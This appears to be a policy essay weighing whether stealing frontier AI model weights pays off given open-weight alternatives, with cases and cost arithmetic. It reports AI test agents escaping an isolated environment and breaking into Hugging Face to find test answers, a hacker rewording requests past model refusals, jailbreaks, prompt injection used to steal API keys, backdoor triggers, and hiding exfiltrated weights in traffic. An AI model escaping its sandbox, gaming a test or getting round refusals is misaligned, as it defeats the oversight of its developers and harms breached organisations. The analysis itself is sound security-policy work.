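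For ordinary work, a thief's best alternative to stealing a model may be to pay for the service. Anyone who can open an account gets the newest public model, which will soon be better than the stolen one, and doesn't have to run hardware. Stolen weights are more useful than an account only for work that the developer would notice, refuse or not support.

Anyone can also run an open-weight model in private or fine-tune it for a special purpose, so for those uses a stolen model offers only greater ability. Brundage mentions that no open-weight release can substitute for a model trained on very sensitive data. An open-weight model that caught up in general ability would still not have been trained on that data.

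Stolen weights also give access to abilities that the developer withholds, so a closed model's public score understates what a thief could do with it. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and hacking at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April that nobody outside the companies chosen to have access could test Mythos Preview, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). That knowledge about a rival's best model is useful to a state even if it has no other use for the model.

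Lohn added that AI companies had become more tempting targets because they held a backlog of thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities. An intruder might prefer that list to the weights because it would be much smaller and easier to copy, and would stay useful until software makers fixed the flaws, however good open-weight models became.

A withheld model can be only slightly better than an open-weight one. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes two tests by the company Vals in simulated corporate networks. DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73% of the hacking tasks on average. Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. The two did equally well on some tasks. Stealing Daybreak for this kind of work would have gained a thief eight percentage points. But an average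 from two tests can hide a few hard tasks that only the stronger model can do, and those may be the ones a thief cares about.

A thief can learn relatively little from the weights about how the developer made the model. Banerjee thinks they show the architecture and not much else, while Nevo says a thief can't always work out even the full architecture. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief could question it about the company's methods. A reader of his post doubted this would work, since leading models don't explain how they were trained, but thought a thief might recover some of the training data. Banerjee also points out that an attacker who can steal the weights has probably stolen many of the company's technical secrets too.

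### Subtracting the costs

One way to value stolen weights is by the training cost the thief avoids. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei also guessed. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $126 million to match four months later and $50 million after a year. These figures apply to a thief who would otherwise train such a model, and are too high for one who could download a model nearly as good.

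A thief still has to pay to run the stolen model. Ord considers a future in which training stops growing and developers instead use 100 times as much computing to answer each question. In that future, a thief who used the model as widely as its developer does would spend far more on running it than the developer had spent on training it. Training has kept growing since he wrote, so his scenario is at most partly right, but running costs do limit what a thief can do at scale. They matter much less for a small number of attacks. In the Vals tests, an attack cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model, a difference of at most about $13,000 over 300 attacks.

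Someone with an open-weight model can make up for some of its weakness by letting it work longer. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much computing per answer improves results about as much as using five times as much in pretraining. He warns that relying too heavily on such formulas could hide how much the benefit depends on the task, and notes that many methods stop helping after a certain point. Extra computing helps most when someone can check the answer, for example by testing whether an exploit works. An open-weight model could therefore close part of the gap in hacking, where a thief might otherwise have a strong reason to steal a closed one.

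A thief also risks discovery. Banerjee notes that a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. This makes it risky for a thief to publish the model or sell access to it, but doesn't catch one who uses it privately. The thief also has reason to worry about hidden instructions in the model. Lohn cited research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model, and he thinks the Chinese government is wary of American models partly for this reason.

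A rough break-even calculation compares these costs with the advantage. If the break-in costs $10 million, RAND's upper figure for a standard state operation, and the thief sees a one-in-ten chance of a discovery that would cost it $100 million in sanctions and lost business, the expected cost is $20 million. The theft then pays off if a point-month is worth more than about $3.6 million to the thief with a four-month lag, or about $0.9 million with a seven-month lag. These amounts are invented, apart from RAND's figure, and a state that wants one particular ability wouldn't value points evenly. Still, the length of the lag could determine whether the same operation is worth its cost.

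### When is a theft worth little, and when is it worth a lot?

Published estimates range from almost nothing to years of progress, mostly because they compare the stolen model with different things. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Nevo said that theft might put an attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. That could be true of a country that had to develop its own models from far behind, but it is too high for anyone who can download an open-weight model that trails by four to nine months.

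Banerjee gives one of the few price estimates. He guesses that other countries might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but he isn't sure the weights have much financial value, because selling access to the model probably wouldn't be profitable, the weights give little insight into research, and open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind. By the formula, if the lag is two months, a month-old model gives a thief just 0.6 point-months, so a $100 million price works out to $160 million per point-month. If the lag is seven months, that falls to about $4.4 million. Judged by the lag alone, $100 million could be far too high or quite reasonable.

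Stealing a closed model adds almost nothing if the model has been on sale for several months and the thief copies it once for general work. By the time the thief has it running, a free open-weight model may be as good, and a paid account would have been better from the start. Most closed models in use at any time have been on sale that long.

A theft adds a lot when the developer hasn't released the model, especially if the model speeds up AI research or has a dangerous ability that open-weight models lack. It also adds a lot when the thief can keep returning, even if each stolen model is only slightly better than the open-weight ones. These results fit Brundage's view that some weights will always be worth protecting, but not all. A laboratory may not know whether a model's weights are worth protecting until it has finished training and testing the model, and by then the weights are already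 on its servers.

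## Which states, criminals or terrorists would still steal weights?

States with large hacking operations have the strongest remaining reasons to steal a closed model's weights. They could probably do it, and some of what they want, such as a close look at a rival's system, isn't available from open-weight models. Criminals have so far found it easier to steal access to closed models than the models themselves. Terrorists might benefit from a model without safeguards, but few could break into an AI laboratory, and open-weight models already offer most of what they would gain.

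### Known leaks and attempts

The best-documented loss of a leading model's weights was a leak that involved no break-in. In early March 2023, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 65 billion weights, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). Meta had intended to share LLaMA only with approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society, but each approval put the files on another computer outside Meta's control.

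More recent cases mostly concern access to models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies. By planting instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment, the attacker obtained the vendor's API keys for several providers' models. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model and identifies the account to bill. The attacker tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in about four days. The attacker's stated goal was to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen attempts to do so failed.

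In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open-weight models. OpenAI said the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test they were taking. They combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers. The agents weren't trying to steal weights, but the incident showed that AI agents could get into an AI company's systems without human direction.

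The public record probably misses some thefts. People learned of the LLaMA leak because somebody posted the weights, whereas a spy agency that copied a model would keep quiet. The public would find out only if the laboratory noticed the theft and disclosed it.

### States with leading laboratories of their own

China's intelligence services can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro like anyone else, and they could ask Chinese developers for unreleased models. For ordinary work, a stolen American model would therefore add a few months of progress at most, and distillation may provide part of that gain without theft of the weights. Just Security raised the concern that abilities copied through distillation could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems through military-civil fusion, China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces.

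If a state wants to study a rival's system, however, a different model is a poor substitute. With Claude's weights, an agency could try millions of prompts without Anthropic noticing. It could also calculate which changes to a prompt most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, while someone with an ordinary account has to guess and risks a ban. The agency could then attack companies or government offices that rely on Claude, for instance by hiding text in a document that makes their AI assistant leak files. Some of these attacks work on several models, so practising on an open-weight one helps a little, but attacks developed on the real weights are more reliable. The stolen weights also stay useful for as long as the targets keep using that model.

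A short lead can also be enough for a single intelligence operation. Suppose an agency wants to hack a foreign ministry that keeps its software up to date, and only the newest closed model can build a working exploit. The agency uses the stolen model once, installs a backdoor and reads the ministry's email. Free models catch up four months later, but the backdoor may still be there. The SolarWinds hackers stayed inside their victims' systems for months.

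Some hackers in China have chosen a closed American model over those available at home. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, including two undergraduates. They used Claude to run teams of agents that gathered information on foreign governments and searched security products for unknown flaws while the operators were away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic does not name a government employer, but says some of the collected material matched state intelligence priorities.

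The group could have used a Chinese model without revealing its work to an American company, which suggests it thought Claude was worth the risk. But Anthropic can't see the hackers who chose a Chinese model instead, and GLM-5.3 came out only at the end of the period. The group also got Claude's help without stealing any weights, so its choice is stronger evidence that hackers want a better model than that they would steal one.

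### States without a leading laboratory

Russia has skilled hackers but no developer near the frontier. Anthropic disrupted a Russian espionage operation whose methods fit public reports about the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and blames for the SolarWinds hack. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote and rebuilt it until it no longer was.

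Until mid-2026, stealing weights would have let a state, criminal or terrorist group use a strong model while hiding its methods from Anthropic. Open-weight models now offer the same privacy, so the main gain from theft would be a more capable model. That gain may be slightly larger for Russia than for China, because Russia's best alternative is a public model, while China could also use unpublished ones. But Russia would find it harder than China to train the stolen model further.

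A shortage of chips matters less for spying than for selling access to a model. An intelligence service needs to run only as many copies as its operators can use. Saxe estimates in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 can run on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and a country that can't buy those legally could still smuggle in a few dozen.

A country already under heavy sanctions also has less to lose if somebody discovers the theft. In the earlier break-even example, the risk of sanctions and lost business made up half of the expected cost of $20 million. Without that risk, and with a four-month lag, a single theft would break even if each point-month were worth about $1.8 million, instead of $3.6 million. Open-weight models have still reduced what such a state gains from theft.

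### Which models do criminals use?

In early 2026, criminals still mostly preferred closed models, even though they disliked the restrictions. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found many people on criminal forums who wanted to run their own models to avoid bans and keep their work private. They estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that local models hallucinated. One seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive".

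According to Transmit Security, CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Google found that some supposedly private criminal models were only wrappers around commercial services. Criminals may not use the models they talk about most, but the cases that investigators have examined in detail also suggest that criminals rely on commercial services.

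A single developer used a commercial programming tool from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to write VoidLink, a set of malware for Linux computers. The developer's plan called for three teams to work for 30 weeks, but the tool produced more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. Check Point Research at first thought a whole team had written it.

In one case, a hacker with modest skills used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Investigators obtained the hacker's working files, according to Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and stressed that the work was authorised. Uren thinks the hacker could now automate as much of the work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model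 that runs locally.

Many criminals steal API keys. A stolen key can be resold, the legitimate customer pays for the computing, and the provider's records point to that customer. Anthropic found that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts and extortion, took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A French-speaking hacker who targeted European political parties ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

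For most crime, a stolen API key is better than stolen weights. Keys are much easier to steal, they work with the newest public models, and the thief doesn't need any chips. The provider can cancel a key, but criminals can steal another. The developer's safeguards still apply with a stolen key. Avoiding them would be the main advantage of stealing weights, but open-weight models now offer that too.

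Criminals don't always use the best model available to the public. Anthropic found people using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for malicious hacking, but found no such use of its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. If criminals can make money with weaker models, a model that is a few months ahead is worth little to them.

Open-weight models do less to weaken the motive for extortion. A gang that stole a laboratory's weights could demand money for not publishing them, without ever running the model. The ransom would depend on the laboratory's losses, which could be far greater than the model's value to the gang. In the cases Anthropic describes, one attacker sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of a company's data. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from another company and put it on a public website to force payment.

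Criminals have already moved a terabyte of data, about the size of some leading models, out of a victim's systems. A laboratory that limits outbound traffic would be a harder target. Even so, a $2 million ransom would cover the $1 million that RAND assumes a criminal syndicate could spend on a break-in. The weights of a model that a laboratory is still selling might fetch much more.

### Does GLM-5.2 matter more to crime than Mythos?

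In June 2026, shortly after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Saxe argued that the release was a bigger security problem than the restricted Mythos models. Until then, a criminal who wanted an agent capable of long hacking tasks had to use a closed service. Even someone who got past the refusals with a fake account left a record of their methods and targets, which the provider could examine later. Saxe thinks being watched this way discouraged many attackers.

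He argues that GLM-5.2 changed this because it was the first open-weight model widely considered good enough for long tasks, and because its users leave no records with a provider. He expects criminals to fine-tune it to accept any request and then sell access, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He thinks restricting Mythos denied defenders a closely monitored model while attackers gained one that nobody could monitor. He would rather help defenders adopt AI faster, even if some attackers also get access to closed models.

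Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past its refusals, a security consultant told Axios. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that by mid-July, underground markets were selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services. It also reported that a lone hacker had used AI agents for most of a ransomware attack, including writing the exploit code and negotiating with the victim.

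The evidence that monitoring held criminals back is weaker. Closed services did catch some people, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking activity in the year to March 2026. But the hacker with 14 victims kept working after ten warnings, and stolen keys let others pose as real customers. One reader of Saxe's post was surprised that DeepSeek's V4 models, which are also open-weight and capable, had not become popular with criminals, and suggested that large models were still hard to run. The consultant who described the forums to Axios said much of the AI-written malware he saw wasn't very good, because few criminals had the skill to use these tools well.

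Saxe's comparison is most convincing for ordinary crime, where privacy and cost matter more than the last few months of progress, and less convincing for attacks that only the strongest model can carry out. His case for giving more people access to Mythos also depends on Anthropic keeping the model's weights secure, because a thief would have a stronger model than GLM-5.2 and could use it without being monitored.

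### Would terrorists steal weights or download them?

Most terrorist plots have budgets too small to cover a theft from a laboratory. Zhang cites a study of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The criminal syndicate RAND describes has a budget up to 20 times that size. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Zhang quotes, also says that the people who would benefit most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to carry out a theft on that scale.

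Some terrorists could have the money or access needed to steal weights. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million in today's money on its programme to make sarin, the nerve agent it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That is nearly seven times the budget RAND assumes for a standard operation by a state. A sympathiser working at an AI laboratory might already have access to the weights and so would need hardly any money.

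Free models offer a group like this much of what it would get by stealing weights. CBS News reports that more than 8,000 models with their refusals removed are available on Hugging Face. It also reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which then gave detailed answers about explosives and chemical weapons. CBS News does not report that any expert checked whether those answers would work. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial also got little measurable benefit from models that did well on written questions.

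Running a large model is expensive, even if its weights are free. Zhang puts the price of an Nvidia H100, an older chip than the H200, at about $40,000. Eight chips at that price would cost $320,000, more than the total budget of almost any plot in the study. A group could rent chips or use a smaller model, but the rental company might notice something suspicious, and smaller models are less capable. Someone with stolen weights would face the same costs.

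Closed providers can see patterns of use that they would miss if people ran their own models. Anthropic's September report included five cases of biological research that might have helped weapons development (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). The scientists had bypassed regional blocks and tried to hide the purpose of their work (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). In May, one asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

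Anthropic banned the accounts but couldn't tell what the scientists intended, since such experiments can also help to develop vaccines. The scientists were trained researchers rather than terrorists. The cases show that a provider can notice when somebody hides their work and can warn others. With an open-weight model, nobody would have seen the requests.

A terrorist worried about detection would have reason to avoid closed services, but would probably download a model rather than steal one. The larger danger is that somebody else steals a stronger model and publishes it, as a criminal gang might if a laboratory refused to pay a ransom. Terrorists would then get the weights without the money or skill the theft required. Open-weight models reduce this danger only to the extent that they are already as capable as the stolen model.

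### Testing a taxonomy of attackers

Labels such as "terrorist" or "criminal" hide differences in what people can do. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 AI developers and found that many described attackers vaguely or not at all. One company specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million for computing, while others used words such as "low-skilled". He proposes describing each attacker by six attributes, with four tiers for infrastructure and five for the others:

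| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Uses a model through an existing interface | Makes breakthroughs in AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing about the relevant field | Has mastered it and can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | One person, or a few who share all the work | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities that run for years |
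| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months |

The taxonomy is meant to help developers design safety tests before they publish weights, but it also helps distinguish between potential thieves. One of Zhang's examples is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million. The group might have as much money as RAND's syndicate, but it plans only a day to a week ahead, so it would probably look for an easier victim than a laboratory. A sympathiser inside a laboratory has little money but can access restricted systems. Calling either of them "moderately capable" would leave out these differences in money, planning and access.

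Zhang's examples show how hard the tiers are to apply. He describes a radicalised microbiology researcher who has barely used AI beyond ordinary chatbots, yet places this person in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who can deploy and control a model themselves. The first tier fits the description better. The difference matters because someone in the first tier would need help to run an open-weight model, let alone a stolen one.

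The cases from 2026 raise a bigger problem with organisational capacity. Zhang treats a group's size and structure as a limit on what it can attempt, but VoidLink's developer did work that looked like a team's, and the hacker who attacked European parties used AI agents as staff. Zhang allowed for AI shortening attacks by adding tiers for plans of less than a day and less than a week, but made no similar allowance for AI replacing people. RAND's categories also count people, so they could underestimate small groups for the same reason.

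The taxonomy also leaves out the best model an attacker could use without stealing and how much they fear getting caught, both of which affect whether they would steal weights. China and Russia could score similarly on most attributes despite having different alternatives and exposure to sanctions. The top tiers are also very broad. A state that spends $20 million on an operation is in the same financial tier as one that spends $1 billion, even though RAND would expect only the larger operation to threaten a laboratory at SL4.

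### Easier break-ins and smaller prizes

Open-weight models that are good at hacking make it easier to break into a laboratory, but they also make most stolen models less valuable. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, said his own agents already produced similar results and "don't even have to use the latest models" (Satter, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). One intrusion that Anthropic describes went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

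Which of these effects is larger depends on the model. Suppose a new open-weight model shortens the lag from six months to four and also halves the cost of a break-in. By the earlier formula, a closed model stolen a month after its release is worth 36% as much as before, so each dollar spent on the theft brings 28% less. A model stolen two months before its release is worth 56% as much, so each dollar brings about 12% more. The halved cost is invented, but the example shows how progress in open-weight models could push thieves towards unreleased models.

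The difficulty of stealing weights would fall most for attackers who couldn't previously have broken in. The strongest states already have enough skilled people, and most criminals still have little reason to want the weights. The largest change may therefore be for states with middling hacking ability, which have uses for an unreleased model and might become able to break into a laboratory.

Better hacking tools do less to help a thief get the weights out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already taken over a server and reached the unencrypted weights. The attacker still has to send a huge file through the server's network, and a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one. As the title suggests, compressing the file makes this easier. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that defenders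 also benefit because a model server's work is predictable and its output is mostly text. But customers use these servers so heavily that an intruder has plenty of ordinary traffic to hide pieces of the file in.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards on closed models blocked some of its work, which they wrongly flagged as an attack. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A laboratory could defend itself with its own unreleased model, which should be months ahead of anything an intruder can download.

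## Do developers' own open releases undercut their case for costly security?

Developers' open releases have not undercut their case for costly security by much so far. American developers have mostly published models much less capable than the ones they guard. The strongest models anyone can download have mostly come from China, so the American releases have barely changed what a thief would gain. The case for security weakens when a company publishes a model with the same dangerous ability as the one it is protecting.

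The charge against these companies is inconsistency. A company that publishes capable weights has accepted that criminals and hostile states can run them, remove the refusals and keep their copies for good. It seems odd for the same company to call the loss of a somewhat better model a disaster, or to ask anyone else to help pay for preventing it. Each release also gives thieves a better free alternative to stealing the closed model. A cynic would add that the company guards its best model to protect its sales and gives safety as the reason.

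### Open and closed models from the same developer

How far the charge holds depends on the distance between what a company publishes and what it keeps.

| Developer | Open release | Best closed model at the time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | GPT-5 | About four months: gpt-oss was similar to o4-mini, from April 2025 |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Muse Spark | Not measured, but Glimmer is a smaller model |
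| Meta | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Probably large, on indirect evidence |
| Google | Gemma family | Gemini family | Large by design, since Gemma models are small enough to run on one machine |
| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic | 1 to 52 points, depending on the test |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nothing to compare |

Amazon's row uses another company's model because Amazon's benchmark table includes no closed model of its own. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, and Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%. On a private set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. Ergo looks nearly equal to the best closed model on the public benchmark but far behind it on the private one. The private result agrees better with the other evidence on long tasks.

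Amazon's figures also show how much one open release can reduce the value of stealing a closed model. On Amazon's private software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. The best open-weight model before Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 58.6%, so a thief would have gained 26.7 points on this work by stealing Opus 5.5. Ergo scored 65.4%, which cuts the gain by about a quarter, to 19.9 points. But Amazon designed these tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on most of the public benchmarks in the same table, so Ergo did not reduce the gain from theft on those.

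Meta's closed and open models are harder to compare. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August and the larger Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open builds on Muse Spark 1.2, and that Meta keeps its stronger Muse Wonder models closed. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the*. In Amazon's private software tests, Astra scored 80.8% and Muse Spark Open 28.1%. If Muse Wonder Full is about as good as Astra at this work, Meta's open model is far behind its closed one.

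Muse Spark Open also added little to what people could already download. In Meta's own results, reported by Arab48, it scored 76.4 on one programming test, while Kimi K3, which had come out in July, scored 85. Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using software tools.

### When both positions can be true

A company can consistently publish one model and guard another if a threshold of danger lies between them. Let r be the ability of the published model after somebody has removed its safeguards, g the ability of the guarded model, and T the level at which a model gives attackers serious new help. The positions are consistent when

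r < T ≤ g

If only the stronger model is above T, publishing the weaker one gives attackers little, but stealing the stronger one would give them a lot. If both models are below T, theft would hurt the company's sales but not public safety. If both are above it, the company has already published a model that poses the danger it cites. It can then justify its security only by what the guarded model adds, or by other harms of theft, such as letting a spy agency practise attacks on a model that millions of people use.

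OpenAI's position in August 2025 fits this condition, at least by its own measurements. Even the version of gpt-oss that its researchers tuned for misuse usually scored below o3 in biology, and o3 was below the "High" level that OpenAI assigned to the closed ChatGPT Agent. But OpenAI chose the threshold and ran most of the tests itself, and the margin was narrow.

A year later, the gap between OpenAI's open and closed models was much wider. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. Losing Astra's weights to theft would have been far more serious than publishing gpt-oss.

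Meta's two decisions on Muse Spark are harder to reconcile. In April, Meta (2026) judged the closed model safe enough for its Meta AI assistant because "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels. In October, it decided to release Muse Spark Open, which anyone can download and run without the deployment safeguards. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, and it passed release criteria that the company derived from its own safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026). But fine-tuning can undo safety training. The two decisions are therefore consistent only if Meta found the model acceptable without its safeguards, or thought other open-weight models already offered as much.

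This criticism applies less to Google and Amazon. Google's open Gemma models are much weaker than its closed Gemini models. Amazon's data centres run Claude for Anthropic, so some of the most valuable weights Amazon has to guard belong to another company. Publishing Ergo doesn't make the theft of those weights less dangerous.

A company can also guard a model now and publish it later without contradicting itself, if software makers use the time in between to fix the flaws the model could exploit.

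All of this assumes a company knows how capable its models are. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote that the break-in at Hugging Face showed the company had underestimated its models' real hacking ability. OpenAI could respond by tightening the rules for models it still controlled. A company can't correct the same mistake about a model it has already published, so any model it publishes should be well below the threshold.

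### The marginal-risk test

Developers often justify an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do. Testers estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model, usually by fine-tuning it for misuse themselves, then run the same tests on models and tools that are already available. If the new model is not much more dangerous, the developer publishes it.

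OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. The reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody from an attacker who can download an equally good one.

But the answer depends heavily on which models count as available. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests. That was 22 points above the best earlier open-weight model in the comparison, Kimi K3 (32.2%), and 24 points below the closed Claude Mythos 5 (78.0%). GLM-5.3 therefore improved on what people could already download, but it seemed to add nothing if closed models also count as available.

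The first comparison better fits attackers, because closed models have safeguards and some, such as Mythos Preview, are off limits altogether. A closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can misuse it. Stolen accounts and jailbreaks let them do this for some tasks, so leaving closed models out completely would exaggerate the risk of an open release.

Özcan and colleagues also object that companies apply the test by their own rules, with no outside oversight. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The same three researchers had warned in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release, so the least cautious developer sets the baseline for everyone else.

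### How each release raises the baseline

Releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it raises an attacker's chance of building a working exploit by at most five percentage points over the best model already public. If the chance starts at 10%, eight releases could raise it to 50% without any developer breaking the rule.

The arithmetic is general. If H(c) is the expected harm when the best public model has ability c, a release that raises the best ability from c₀ to c₁ adds H(c₁) − H(c₀). When the additions from N releases are summed, the middle terms cancel:

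[H(c₁) − H(c₀)] + [H(c₂) − H(c₁)] + … + [H(c_N) − H(c_{N−1})] = H(c_N) − H(c₀)

Testing each release against the previous one therefore doesn't limit the total increase across releases, which is why Özcan and colleagues call the comparison a moving target.

A developer could answer that refusing to publish would not lower the baseline. If a rival has already released a model at 45%, a company that withholds its own model at 46% gives up the benefits of release and prevents almost nothing. This is true, but every developer in the chain can make the same argument. As with overfishing, a single company can't solve the problem alone.

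One remedy is to compare each release with a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model on a chosen date, and to stop releasing models when the total increase over that reference reaches a limit. Another is to set an absolute limit for each danger. Both would sometimes stop a company from publishing a model that adds almost nothing to what is already available, and both work only if most of the capable developers accept them.

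The baseline can rise without making the public less safe. If browser makers fix their flaws faster, the same exploit-building ability does less harm, and a higher limit becomes reasonable. This reduction in harm is a better reason to raise the limit than someone else having already crossed it.

Each open release raises the baseline, so a laboratory that looks only at marginal value would have slightly less reason to spend on guarding its models, even though dangerous abilities have spread.

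### The industry letter of July 2026

The public argument over open weights intensified after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On 24 July, while the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese developers, a group of companies and organisations published an open letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights.

Reports of how many signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) vary widely, mostly because the list kept growing. The first copy, Nvidia's, has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and Hugging Face. CBS News gives more than 70, while PPC Land (2026) gives 77 and says they all signed on the first day. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 by 2 August. On 3 August, Microsoft's copy put the total at more than 270, and the list on Microsoft's August version has 273 names.

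Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon is also on the August list. Of the five developers in the table, only Anthropic is missing. Many of the other signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software, and cheap models would help their sales.

The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think many outside researchers will find and fix more problems than a few companies could.

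The letter's signatories warn that closed models "can be breached", and give this as a reason not to depend on them alone. This supports having open models as well, but it doesn't show that a breach would be harmless. The letter also doesn't specify how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private. OpenAI and Google could therefore sign it and still guard their best models without contradicting themselves, but readers can't tell from it which models the companies think are safe to publish.

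### Amodei's reply and Brockman's warning

In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei answered that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

He separates two dangers. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether the model's weights are public doesn't affect this danger, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services. His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that don't do what their developers intend. Here he thinks open-weight models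 may carry more risk, because their developers lose control of them. But banning American businesses from using these models would not stop criminals.

He proposed tighter limits on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. The tests would have to cover China to work. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because it is also in China's interest.

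Amodei disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expected biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. He didn't claim to know and wanted testing to settle the question. Such tests would measure directly what a model can do, so they could provide an absolute limit as well as a comparison with earlier releases.

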